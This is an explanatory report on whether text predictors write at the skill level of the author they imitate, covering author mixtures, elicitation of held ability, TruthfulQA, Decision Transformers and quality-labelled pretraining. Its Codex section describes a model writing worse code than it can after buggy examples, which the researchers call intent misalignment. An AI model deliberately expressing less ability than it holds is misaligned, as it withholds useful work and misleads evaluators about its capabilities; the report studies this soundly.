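# Whether a superintelligent text predictor would write at the ability level of the persona it simulates

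## Text predictors, authors and levels of ability

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or fragment of a word, given the text before it. Developers first train it on a very large collection of writing, mostly by people, such as books, news articles, computer code and forum arguments. Any model trained this way is a text predictor. The writers range from specialists to people who are guessing, and the training does not favour the specialists, so it is unclear how competent the network's own writing should be. This is least clear for a superintelligent predictor, a hypothetical text predictor whose internal modelling of the world and of authors far exceeds any human's. Such a system might have worked out the correct answer to a hard medical question and still continue a confused forum thread with a confused reply.

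### Prediction, loss and sampling

A text predictor deals with a passage one token at a time. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write the probability of a whole text as a product: the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. During training an algorithm adjusts the network according to how much probability it had put on the token that the author really wrote. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log P(token). With natural logarithms, a token that received a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and one that received 0.01 costs 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the same loss for whole documents:

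L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)], with documents x drawn from p

Here p is the distribution the training text comes from and p̂ is the model's distribution. The loss is lowest when the two are equal, and it has no term for truth or skill. If an error is more common in the training text than its correction, the best possible predictor gives the error more probability. Kalai and colleagues list this ("garbage in, garbage out") among the reasons models produce falsehoods.

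A trained text predictor outputs a probability for each possible next token, and a separate procedure uses these probabilities to produce text. The simplest procedure draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, adds it to the text and repeats. Most programs also have a temperature setting, T, which raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%. Near zero, the procedure almost always picks the most probable token, which programmers call greedy decoding. A very high temperature makes all the tokens almost equally likely.

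The procedure used to generate text from a model's predictions can spoil the text by itself. When Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, continue a news story, searching for the most probable continuation produced loops of one repeated phrase. Plain sampling drifted into nonsense because the small probabilities of tens of thousands of unlikely tokens added up to a good deal. Length makes this worse. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that if each step has a 3% chance of producing an implausible token, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain one, and everything after it follows on from the mistake. Text spoiled in this way need not resemble the work of any author in the collection. This section is instead about text that is bad because its implied author would have written it badly.

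### Base models and post-training

A base model is a network that has been through only pre-training, the first stage of training. It continues documents. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how a developer can get a crude assistant from a base model by prompting alone. The developer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and a helpful "Assistant", and the likely continuation of the Assistant's turn is a helpful reply.

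Post-training changes the network itself, using example dialogues or rewards for the kind of reply the developer wants. It turns a base model into the kind of chat model most people have used, with the Assistant as its default persona. A persona is the author or character whose text the model is producing, and much of the literature calls the predictor a "simulator" to distinguish it from the personas it simulates. A post-trained model can still continue text as a base model would. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, a post-trained model from Anthropic, a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, the model treated the request as a line in a programming notebook's file and continued the file.

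### A mixture of unknown authors

Knowing who is writing makes the next word easier to guess. A speaker's traits, values and style persist from one document to another, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) points out, so a model that infers them predicts that speaker better. Web pages rarely come with a label for the writer's skill, and the predictor has to go by clues. Probability theory gives the ideal way of doing it:

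P(next | context) = Σ P(a | context) × P(next | a, context), summed over authors a

The first factor is the probability, given the text so far, that author a is writing. The second is the probability that this author would write these words next. More context changes the weights on the authors, and this narrowing of the distribution is called conditioning. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) use the formula, with an integral in place of the sum, to describe base models. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave an earlier version in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, where the hidden variable was a "concept" governing a whole document. They proved, for a simplified kind of artificial text, that adding more examples of one concept to a prompt shrinks the weight on all the others towards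 zero, provided the concepts are distinct enough.

Suppose there is a question with one right answer and three groups of people who write replies to it. Novices are 60% of the writers and answer correctly 20% of the time. Competent writers are 35% and answer correctly 60% of the time. Experts, the remaining 5%, manage 95%. Given the question and nothing else, a perfect predictor produces the right answer with probability

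0.60 × 0.20 + 0.35 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.3775

or 37.75%. The predictor does know the answer in the sense that matters, since it could not put the right probability on an expert's reply without having worked out what experts reply. It gives a wrong answer most of the time anyway, and the loss favours this. A rival predictor that put 95% on the right answer regardless of who was writing would incur an average loss of about 1.88 on whether the reply is right or wrong. Reproducing the mixture costs 0.66.

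Now let the reply begin with an opening line, perhaps a precise restatement of the problem, that 5% of novices, 10% of competent writers and 50% of experts would write. Bayes' rule multiplies each group's share by its chance of writing the line and rescales the results:

| Group | Share of writers | Answers correctly | Writes the opening line | Share after the opening line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
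| Novices | 60% | 20% | 5% | 33.3% |
| Competent writers | 35% | 60% | 10% | 38.9% |
| Experts | 5% | 95% | 50% | 27.8% |

With the new shares, the chance of a right answer rises to about 56%. Experts are ten times as likely as novices to open this way, but novices are so numerous that they still write a third of such openings. A second line with the same odds, independent of the first within each group, would raise the chance to about 82%. A sloppy opening that half of the novices, 10% of the competent writers and 5% of the experts would write lowers it to about 25%, even though the network is the same in every case.

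All this describes only behaviour. A network could match the formula's output without containing a list of authors or computing the sum. What happens inside the network is a separate question for experiment. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence, reporting internal directions for character traits that form early in pre-training and can still steer the model after post-training. This is suggestive, but it falls far short of showing that the model contains a list of authors with a weight for each.

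"Author" should also be read broadly, with *a* in the formula standing for the whole hidden situation behind a text. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a capable model simulates more than a single writer. What people write depends on their surroundings, so a good predictor needs some model of the world around the writer and of how the text came to be collected. For example, an expert may write a wrong answer as a joke or as a decoy in a multiple-choice test.

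A bigger worry is the assumption that the predictor is perfect. Xie and colleagues assume that the model fits its training distribution exactly, and in *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) the predictions converge on the true probabilities only with enough data, an expressive enough network and effective optimisation. Real base models seem to come somewhat close to an exact fit. Kang and colleagues compared model-written turns with human ones from Reddit and two collections of chatbot conversations, using a score on which 1 means that the two sets of text are statistically indistinguishable. Base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97, and their post-trained versions scored well below that. Kalai and colleagues reprint an OpenAI chart on which GPT-4, before reinforcement learning, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that the probability it gave to an option roughly matched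 how often such options were right. Neither result tests whether a base model writing as a novice makes as many mistakes as a novice does, because the first concerns the general resemblance of dialogue turns and the second concerns exam questions.

### Held and expressed ability

The 37.75% in the example describes a predictor in one context and is a poor guide to what the same predictor could do in another. A model's held ability is what it could produce with some prompt, sampling method or small amount of training, while its expressed ability is what it produces in the context it is given. Elicitation means getting a model to express an ability it already holds.

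Marks and colleagues use programming as an example. Pre-training data contain both good and bad code, and base models can write good code but often don't, because it is not always the most probable continuation. They also make a comparison with fiction, in which a character claims that water boils at 50°C. The author may know this is false and want the character to be wrong, or may believe it, and the sentence is identical either way. With a language model, one can at least try a different prompt.

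One can also sample repeatedly. In the worked example, ten independent replies would include at least one right answer about 99% of the time. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites research from 2025 that found the same pattern in real models. After reinforcement learning, a model clearly beats its own base version when each gets a single attempt, but the advantage often disappears when both get a great many. Enough attempts will turn up a right answer by luck on any question with few possible answers, so many-sample results are the strongest evidence on problems where lucky answers are rare.

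*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses "elicitation" for training that only makes behaviours already within the model's reach more reliable, and "creation" for training that extends that reach. The difference between an ability that a model has and one that it could quickly acquire is a matter of degree, and so is what counts as a "small amount" of training.

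### Three questions in one

Whether a superintelligent predictor would write at the level of its persona is really three questions, and they need not have the same answer.

The default level is the ability a model shows when the prompt contains little information about the author. In the example it is 37.75%, and it depends on who wrote the training data. Changing the proportions of novices and experts changes the default, even if what the predictor has learned stays the same.

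Another question is whether the model plays a weak persona at that persona's own level. If the context makes it certain that a novice is writing, the formula gives 20%, and a better predictor should come closer to 20%. Kang and colleagues report that language models struggle to "unknow" things, and that base models reproduce many typical human errors but usually commit them less often than people do. They present this as an open difficulty for the field and give no error rates. If they are right, current models play weak personas too well, a prediction error that the training loss should penalise.

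The ceiling is the highest ability that anyone can draw from the predictor, compared with the best author in its training data. A weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it, so no context takes a perfect predictor, sampled at temperature 1, above the experts' 95% on the example question. Across several fields, though, a predictor can outscore every individual author, because different authors are best at different things. Two specialists who each score 95% in their own field and 60% in the other's would both average 77.5% on a mixed exam, while a predictor that wrote as the right specialist each time would score 95%. Sampling at a low temperature can also raise the score, because it favours the most probable answer, which can be better than a sampled one when the writers' mistakes are scattered. It is harder to say whether a predictor could write convincingly as someone more able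 than anybody in the data, because that depends on how it generalises, which an average over existing authors can't determine.

The answers affect how useful a pure predictor could be. Hubinger and colleagues regard careful conditioning of predictive models as the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models. In one of their examples, the user conditions the model on a researcher starting a project, then asks for an observation of the outcome a year later. If the ceiling is the best human author, a pure predictor used this way could supply large amounts of good human-level research, but little beyond it, once somebody had found a context that implied a good researcher. If the ceiling is higher, the same method could yield work that no person could have done. If the default level is mediocre, a user who just types in a question will get the kind of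 reply such questions usually get.

A wrong answer to a bare question reflects the model's default level and is weak evidence that the ability is missing. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of the same models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. After a failed test, the base version of one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, made a valid further edit 32% of the time, against 64% for the post-trained version. The two versions worked under different test set-ups, so post-training may not account for the whole gap. Still, the base model sometimes recovered from a failed attempt, so it would have been wrong to conclude from its failures alone that it could not.

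## 2020–2021: Early models write at the level of their prompts

OpenAI released GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, in 2020. People gave it tasks by writing the beginning of a document and letting it write the rest, and they soon found that small changes to the beginning could make its work much better or much worse. Arram Sabeti, in *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (2020), generated story openings from four similar prompts, five times each. Sabeti believed that when GPT-3 fails at a task, this proves only that the prompt didn't work. Some users also avoided typos in their prompts because they thought errors would imply a careless author.

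Taken strictly, Sabeti's rule makes it impossible to show that a model lacks an ability, because there is always another prompt to try. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a long, unfinished draft by the blogger nostalgebraist (writing as nost, 2021), discusses this problem. Researchers can test whether a mouse can solve a maze by putting food at the end, since the mouse wants the food, but GPT-3 had no comparable incentive to show what it could do. On this view, much of predicting text is working out which mistakes the writer tends to make and then making them.

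The draft's example is a maths test on which someone gets half the questions wrong. A human with that score probably knew half the material or got tired, but a language model might be able to solve every problem and still get half wrong because it is simulating a student of unspecified skill. Once that student has made one stray mistake, the consistent continuation is to repeat it on every later question.

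If so, prompting tends to underestimate what a model can do. nost thought it also exaggerates what a model gains from size, because a larger model is better at guessing what the person wants, so its score goes up even if its skill at the task hasn't changed. With solved examples in its prompt, GPT-3 did about as well on most of OpenAI's tests as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained a little on each test. Either GPT-3 could do far more than its prompts had brought out, or it had gained very little from its extra size. nost first wrote that nobody knew which was true, but withdrew that claim in November 2021 after reading about P-tuning, a method that fits the prompt by training. P-tuning had made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size, although nost knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3.

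Some failures don't fit any persona, because no human author, however weak, would make them. nost had read tens of thousands of samples, many from a Tumblr bot, and describes one in which GPT-3 summarises a Harry Potter film. Dumbledore dies, then turns up alive in the hospital wing, and the summary becomes a cheerful review of the film. nost came to doubt that a language model has a stable set of skills, and saw only runs of success and failure at imitating thousands of different people. This view is more pessimistic than the idea that a model has fixed abilities that a better prompt can bring out.

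### Telling the model which task it has

In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) measured how much the prompt affected how well two smaller versions of GPT-3 translated French into English. They scored the output with BLEU, which compares a translation with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. OpenAI had relied on few-shot prompts, which contain several solved examples. Reynolds and McDonell tried a bare format, with "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it, and a prompt that describes an expert: "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English".

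| Prompt | Solved examples | Model of about 6.7 billion parameters | Model of about 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Bare format | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Bare format | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Bare format | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Expert translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

In Reynolds and McDonell's own runs on the larger model, both new prompts did better with no examples than OpenAI's format did with ten. OpenAI had reported higher scores for its format than either new prompt achieved, up to 38.3 for the larger model with 64 examples, but Reynolds and McDonell could not repeat them because of limits on the service.

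Reynolds and McDonell argue that the examples mainly help the model identify which of its tasks to perform. Ten sentences are too few to teach it French, so it must already have been able to translate. When OpenAI's format failed without examples, the model had often written another French sentence or a row of blanks instead of attempting a translation. A single example could make the results worse, because the model treated it as the start of a story and carried its content over into the next sentence. They call the author mixture a "superposition of authors", and a good prompt rules out the unwanted continuations.

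The scores show that a model able to translate can still score very low when the prompt doesn't make the task clear. They don't support the conclusion that GPT-3 translated better because it was simulating a better translator. The expert prompt beat the bare format by 3.0 points on the smaller model but scored 0.4 lower on the larger one, and the two prompts differ in layout as well as in the skill they imply. The comparison also lacks a prompt that implies an incompetent translator.

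Reynolds and McDonell also tried prompts that make GPT-3 work through a problem in stages, since an immediate answer leaves no room for intermediate steps. When they asked for f(f(3)), where f(x) is x times x, GPT-3 split the problem into steps but answered 27 instead of 81. In another example, GPT-3 continued a story about a machine that finds the person best qualified to say how to align artificial intelligence with human interests, and the machine chose Elon Musk. A prompt that asks for an expert may only produce the sort of expert that the author of such a story would think of.

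### Bugs in the prompt

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of a weak author more directly in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. The paper introduced Codex, a family of GPT models that OpenAI had trained further on 159 gigabytes of public Python code. The models still predicted text, but now the text was code written by programmers. To test them, the researchers wrote HumanEval, which has 164 short problems, each with a description of a function and automatic checks on whether the code works.

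Codex clearly had more ability than it showed in a single attempt. Its largest version, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% when it had a hundred attempts at each and any success counted. Further training on correct standalone functions raised the single-attempt figure to 37.7%.

For the experiment on bugs, Chen and colleagues wrote a subtly wrong solution to each of 30 problems. They used common programming mistakes, such as an off-by-one error or a single wrong character. Most of this code would run without crashing but return a wrong answer. The researchers then gave Codex three solved problems followed by a new one, and compared how it did when the three solutions were correct and when they were buggy. They also tested it with no examples. The test covered 158 problems at a temperature of 0.2, and the new problem was never one of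 the examples in its prompt.

Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Chen and colleagues plotted the gap but did not state its size in their text. In some runs, they added a comment before the new problem telling the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs. The comment helped a little but did not close the gap. Codex also did significantly worse with no examples than with correct ones, so by default it wrote worse code than it could.

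The researchers had expected Codex to complete confused code with confused code, no matter how well it could write code. They called this behavior misalignment and defined the term to separate it from incompetence. A model is "intent misaligned" if it produces B when the user would prefer A, although it can produce A and can tell when the user wants A and when B. Their definition of capability is close to held ability, but it also covers what someone could bring out by altering the network directly, and any skill the model must have to do some other task it can do.

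By this definition, a model can be misaligned without having a motive. The correct examples showed that Codex could write better code. Chen and colleagues did not test whether it could tell what the user wanted. They assumed that a little training would be enough to make it recognise the instruction to write correct code. This is plausible, but their claim that Codex was misaligned depends on it.

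### Common misconceptions

Many questions draw poor answers even when nobody has planted mistakes in the prompt. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model tested replied "You smash a mirror," while the largest replied that you would have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call the largest model's answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is likely given the training text. A model that predicts such text better should give more of these answers.

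An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "no comment" qualified. The researchers therefore also judged whether each answer was informative. The default prompt was a short trivia quiz. For the largest model, they also tried a "helpful" prompt that encouraged truthful answers and a "harmful" one that discouraged them.

| GPT-3 model and prompt | True | Informative | True and informative |
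|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters, default | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion, default | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion, default | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion, default | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| 175 billion, helpful | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| 175 billion, harmful | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

A human participant with internet access gave true answers to 94% of the questions they attempted, and answers that were both true and informative to 87%.

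The well-known finding is that the larger models were less truthful, but the share of answers that were both true and informative, shown in the last column, hardly changed between 1.3 billion and 175 billion parameters. The drop in truthfulness came mostly from the largest model replacing vague replies that happened to be true with definite false ones. The smaller models' evasiveness can't fully explain the result, though, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, where they only had to assign probabilities to answers that Lin and colleagues had written.

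The trend also appeared on questions that the researchers hadn't tried on the largest GPT-3 beforehand. They had tried 437 others on it and dropped any that it consistently got right, which might have produced the trend. On the 380 untried questions, the average truth score fell from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.28 for the largest, with a low of 0.26 at 6.7 billion parameters. GPT-Neo/J, a separate family of models that played no part in choosing the questions, also became less truthful with size.

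The helpful prompt raised GPT-3's truthfulness from 20% to 58%, but nearly all of the increase came from answers that gave no information. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose by about three percentage points, and none of the six prompts that Lin and colleagues tried on the largest model got it above 24%. The helpful prompt made GPT-3 more cautious, and there is little sign that it elicited correct answers that the model was capable of giving but had not given without it.

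By early 2022, other researchers had tested newer models. One Anthropic model allows something close to a controlled comparison on the multiple-choice version of the test. As a plain predictor, it became less truthful with size, as GPT-3 had. When Anthropic trained it to behave as if a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers were always present, it improved at large sizes. So did InstructGPT, which OpenAI had post-trained on human preferences, and Gopher, whose developers had filtered its training text more heavily for scientific sources. WebGPT, a GPT-3 model with a web browser, scored highest on the main test but still far below the human participant. All these models are now several generations old, so their scores don't indicate how often a 2026 chat model repeats superstitions.

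### A worse author or a distracted model

The mixture of authors predicts the Codex result, because buggy examples shift the weight towards programmers who write bugs. But mistakes in the context might also leave a model temporarily unable to write good code, whichever programmer it simulates. Chen and colleagues thought this was unlikely to matter much, since GitHub is full of poor code and their bugs were common ones. Their argument is reasonable, but they did not test it.

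The design of the Codex experiment does exclude another explanation, that the bugs in the prompt directly caused the new code to fail. Those bugs were in finished solutions to other problems, and nothing in them prevented the next function from being correct. By contrast, *Buggy-HumanEval*, a test set in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), puts the bug inside the function that the model has to finish. The researchers reversed an operator in a correct solution, such as changing a plus to a minus, and kept the altered program only if it failed a check. A model that simply continues from such a beginning will usually fail whatever level it is writing at, because the bug is already there.

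The gap grows with model size, which is some evidence for the author explanation, since a more capable model should be harder to distract and better at inferring what kind of programmer wrote its prompt. However, a larger model also solves more problems to begin with, so it can lose more of them. Codex with 300 million parameters solved 13.2% of HumanEval in one try, against 28.8% for the largest version. If buggy examples eliminated a quarter of every model's successes, the gap would grow from 3.3 points to 7.2 even if larger models matched their prompts no more closely. The growing gap would be good evidence only if larger models also lost a larger proportion of their successes.

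The instruction to write correct code doesn't help distinguish between the two explanations. A distracted model couldn't follow it, and a good predictor might reasonably still predict buggy code in a file that already has three bugs. The runs without examples are a little more useful, because Codex fell short of its best there with no planted bugs to distract it. But correct examples may have helped partly by showing the model what the task was, as they did in translation.

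TruthfulQA contains the result that best distinguishes imitation from a loss of competence. Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia or common sense, while keeping its form. Larger models did better on the edited questions, and the largest did well. A model confused by the format should have done badly on both sets. Rewording the original questions made little difference, so odd phrasing didn't cause the wrong answers either. Lin and colleagues accept that a subtler weakness related to the questions' meaning is harder to rule out.

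The trivia result is evidence about the default level, since nothing in the prompt marked the author as weak. It doesn't show whether GPT-3 had learned the right answers, and the modest effect of the helpful prompt suggests that often it hadn't. The Codex experiment shows that the model could do better, but the reason for the decline is uncertain. Together, the two results make it likely that the level at which early base models wrote depended partly on the prompt. Neither shows how closely a model's level matches that of a particular author.

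Another way to separate the explanations is to test whether the effect spreads to unrelated subjects. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that a model groups authors who share features, and uses the group to tell true statements from false ones and to predict how its members will behave in situations where it never saw them. The paper reports supporting evidence from language models and a synthetic set-up. If the proposal is right, mistakes about one subject should make a model less truthful about an unrelated one. Distraction alone gives less reason to expect this, particularly when the new question is easy.

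The cleanest test would keep mistakes out of the context and vary only what the model is told about the author's skill, as later experiments with expert and novice personas do. Chen and colleagues suggested including that information in the training data. Developers would label the code by quality, then ask for the "high quality" label when they used the model.

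## 2021–2025: Training on text labelled by quality

If a model writes at a low level by default, the most direct remedy is to label its training text by quality, as the Codex researchers suggested. In the author mixture, the label is another clue about who is writing, much stronger than an opening line. The idea is easiest to study in games and simulated robotics, where every attempt has a score and researchers have proved under what conditions it works.

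### Asking for a score

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act so as to collect reward, usually by trial and error. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) instead trained a GPT-style network on a fixed collection of recorded runs, many of them poor, treating each run as a kind of text.

A run is a series of states, actions and rewards. Before training, the researchers replaced each reward with the "return-to-go", which is the total reward from that step to the end of the run:

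R̂_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T

A run that earned rewards of 0, then 2, then 3 has the labels 5, 5 and 3, because each label is the total reward from that step onward. The network receives the sequence R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, ..., where R̂ is a label, s is a state and a is an action, and it learns to predict only the actions. To use the network, someone sets the first label to the score they want. After the network outputs an action, the program carries it out and subtracts the resulting reward from the label to get the next one. The network has learned to play like both the good and the bad players in the recordings, and the label selects which it plays like.

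Training with quality labels can raise performance far above the default level. In one test, a player had to pick up a key in the first room, cross an empty second room and open a door in the third. Random actions succeeded 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 runs of random actions, a network that imitated them without labels succeeded 1.6% of the time, while the Decision Transformer, trained with labels and prompted for success, succeeded 94.6% of the time. However, a network that imitated only the successful runs succeeded 95.1% of the time, so labels had no advantage over discarding the failures on this task.

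Training on data labelled by quality had an advantage over imitating only the best data on some Atari games, where data were scarcer. On Breakout, with scores scaled so that a professional player gets 100, imitating the best 10% of the data scored 28.5 and imitating all of it scored 138.9. The Decision Transformer, which used labelled data, averaged 267.5, although its three training runs varied a lot. Poorly played games still contain information about how the game works, and a model trained with labels can learn from them without having to play badly.

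What should happen is less clear when the requested score is higher than any in the data. The exact conditional probability of an action given a score that never occurred is undefined, so the result depends on how the network generalises. Chen, Lu and colleagues requested a wide range of scores, and on every task the score achieved was highly correlated with the score requested. On the game Seaquest, requests above the best score in the data still worked, which they took as evidence that the model can "sometimes" extrapolate. But the model scored only 2.5 on Seaquest, on the scale where a professional gets 100, and improving on such weak play is presumably much easier than improving on the best play there is.

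### When the best request gives the best result

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what an ideal version of such a model would do. If β(a | s) is how often the recorded players took action a in state s, and g is the requested return, the model chooses actions with probability

π(a | s) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

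This is another application of Bayes' rule, conditioning on a score instead of the opening line used in the earlier example. The model starts from what the recorded players did and gives more weight to actions that tended to precede the requested score.

Their main theorem limits how far the result can fall short of the request. It has three conditions:

1. *Coverage.* From every starting state, the recorded players achieve the requested return with probability at least α.
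2. *Near-determinism.* Each action has a usual reward and a usual next state, and the probability of anything else happening is at most ε.
3. *Consistency.* The target falls by exactly the reward received at each step, as it does in the Decision Transformer.

For a task of H steps, with each reward between 0 and 1, the average shortfall is then at most ε(1/α + 2)H². If a task has ten steps, something unusual happens one time in a thousand, and one recorded run in ten achieves the requested score, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If only one run in a thousand achieves that score, the bound rises to about 100, which guarantees nothing because the shortfall can't exceed 10.

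The theorem guarantees that the model will act optimally if chance plays no part, the requested return is the best achievable, and some of the data achieve that return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that the quality of the best runs in the data fundamentally limits the method.

The coverage condition is hard to meet on long tasks. If players make the right move one time in ten at each of ten steps, a perfect run turns up once in ten billion attempts, even though every right move appears in the data many times. The paper gives a deterministic example in which the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the length of the task. Older methods based on dynamic programming avoid this problem because they estimate the value of individual steps and can join the good parts of different runs, which is known as stitching. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return-conditioned models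 can't do this in general, even with infinite data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists stitching as "the central limitation" of Decision Transformers and covers several variants designed to deal with it.

The same difficulty could arise with text. Suppose some people write proofs that are excellent until a mistake in the last step, while others write proofs that start badly but finish well. If each label covers a whole proof, none of these proofs gets the top label, even though the data contain everything needed for a perfect one. A language model might still combine the good parts, since networks generalise, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

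Methods that could stitch did better than return conditioning on most of the standard datasets that Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried. The gap was largest on mazes, where the recorded behaviour was highly random. Return conditioning did well on a small set of human demonstrations of pen handling that were already good.

### Luck

A high score can also come from luck. Suppose a safe action always scores 5, and a gamble scores 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. If half of 1,000 recorded runs take the safe action and half gamble, the data contain 500 safe runs labelled 5, about 50 gambles labelled 10 and about 450 gambles labelled 0. Every run labelled 10 is a gamble, so a model asked for a score of 10 always gambles and averages 1, whereas it would score 5 if asked for 5.

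*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses a similar example in which the safe action always earns 1. One of the gambles also earns 1 some of the time but loses 2.5 on average. Of the recorded runs that earned exactly 1, a third took that gamble, so a model asked to earn 1 takes it a third of the time and loses 0.17 on average. More data doesn't help, because the model already correctly predicts what people who earned 1 did. Paster and colleagues prove that a model of this kind can reliably achieve a goal only if knowing that a run reached it gives no information about how chance events turned out.

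A more modest request would fix the problem in the first gamble, but this doesn't always work. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a case in which the only possible scores are 0 and 1. To use round numbers, suppose one player in ten takes a good action that succeeds 90% of the time, and the other nine take a bad one that succeeds 10% of the time. Each group's successes make up 9% of all runs, so half of the successes come from the bad action. A model asked for success therefore takes the good action only half the time and succeeds 50% of the time, when always taking the good action would succeed 90% of the time.

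Paster and colleagues address this problem by changing the labels. Their method, ESPER, groups runs by how the player behaved, using a training penalty to keep information about chance events out of the grouping. It then labels each run with its group's average return. In the example with payoffs of 5 and 10, all the gambles would be labelled 1, and the highest label would be the safe 5. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, agents trained with the usual labels won at most 57% of games, while agents trained with ESPER's labels won 81%. Training on all 5 million frames of data instead of 5% of them did not improve results with the usual labels. ESPER's labels also matched the levels of the two programs that had played the recorded games, a random player and an expert. The labels therefore reflected the player's skill, which is close to labelling a text by its author.

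How much luck matters for text depends on what the label measures. A proof's validity depends only on the proof, so an ideal predictor asked for a valid proof would produce one, even if some authors in its training data had reached valid proofs by luck. The number of votes a forum post received, or whether a share tip made money, depends on events outside the text, so asking for the top label will favour authors who took gambles. If a predictor is far from ideal and can't distinguish a valid argument from an invalid one, the label "valid" is partly noise to it, and some of what it learns to imitate under that label will be guesswork that happened to be right.

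### Good and bad text

AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, used correctness and difficulty labels. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes training the model first on public code, then on contest problems with both correct and incorrect human submissions. In the contest data, 27% of the C++ submissions were correct. A header above each problem gave its difficulty rating, tags for the type of algorithm, the programming language and whether the submission was correct.

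When generating programs with AlphaCode, the researchers always asked for a correct solution. They chose the problem's tags at random, along with its difficulty rating (from 800 to 3500), which describes the problem rather than the programmer. They found that this randomness could improve results, possibly because it made the attempts more varied. The correctness label was one of several changes that they say raised the share of problems solved. But asking for a correct solution can't supply an ability that the model lacks, and about 99% of the programs AlphaCode generated still failed the example tests in the problem statement.

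Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, added labels to the pre-training text and compared this with alternative methods. They trained small models (124 million parameters) on 3.3 billion tokens. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. In separate experiments, "bad" meant offensive language, personal information such as email addresses, or breaches of Python's style guide. After training, they had the models generate text following a "good" marker.

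The average toxicity score of the models' text fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with labels. Removing the bad documents beforehand also worked well, but on two of the three tasks it did more damage to the models' general ability than any other method. Labelling from the start also worked better than ordinary pre-training followed by labelled training. For personal information, the score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels for the second half of training and 0.0023 with labels for only the last tenth. (The usual forms of post-training, including training by reward, came to do much of this work in chat models.)

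These labels measured manners, privacy and formatting, but not whether the writer was right. In the one test of problem-solving in code, the HumanEval benchmark from the Codex paper, models that had learned from style labels solved fewer problems than ordinary models. Only filtering closed the gap when each model had a hundred attempts. There is good evidence that a label can change which of the available kinds of text a model writes by default, but the label has to measure the quality the user cares about.

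### Labels for the source

A label can also affect how much a model learns. Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), trained models on invented biographies and measured how much of the information they stored. When seven-eighths of the training tokens came from junk biographies, the models stored much less of the useful material unless training went on far longer. Putting one special token at the start of every useful biography restored most of the lost storage. With the token, models that saw each useful fact 300 times stored as much as models that saw it 100 times with no junk. The models learned in training that the token marked text worth learning, though nothing in it identified the text as reliable. In this report's terms, the junk had reduced the models' held ability, so no prompt could have made up for it afterwards.

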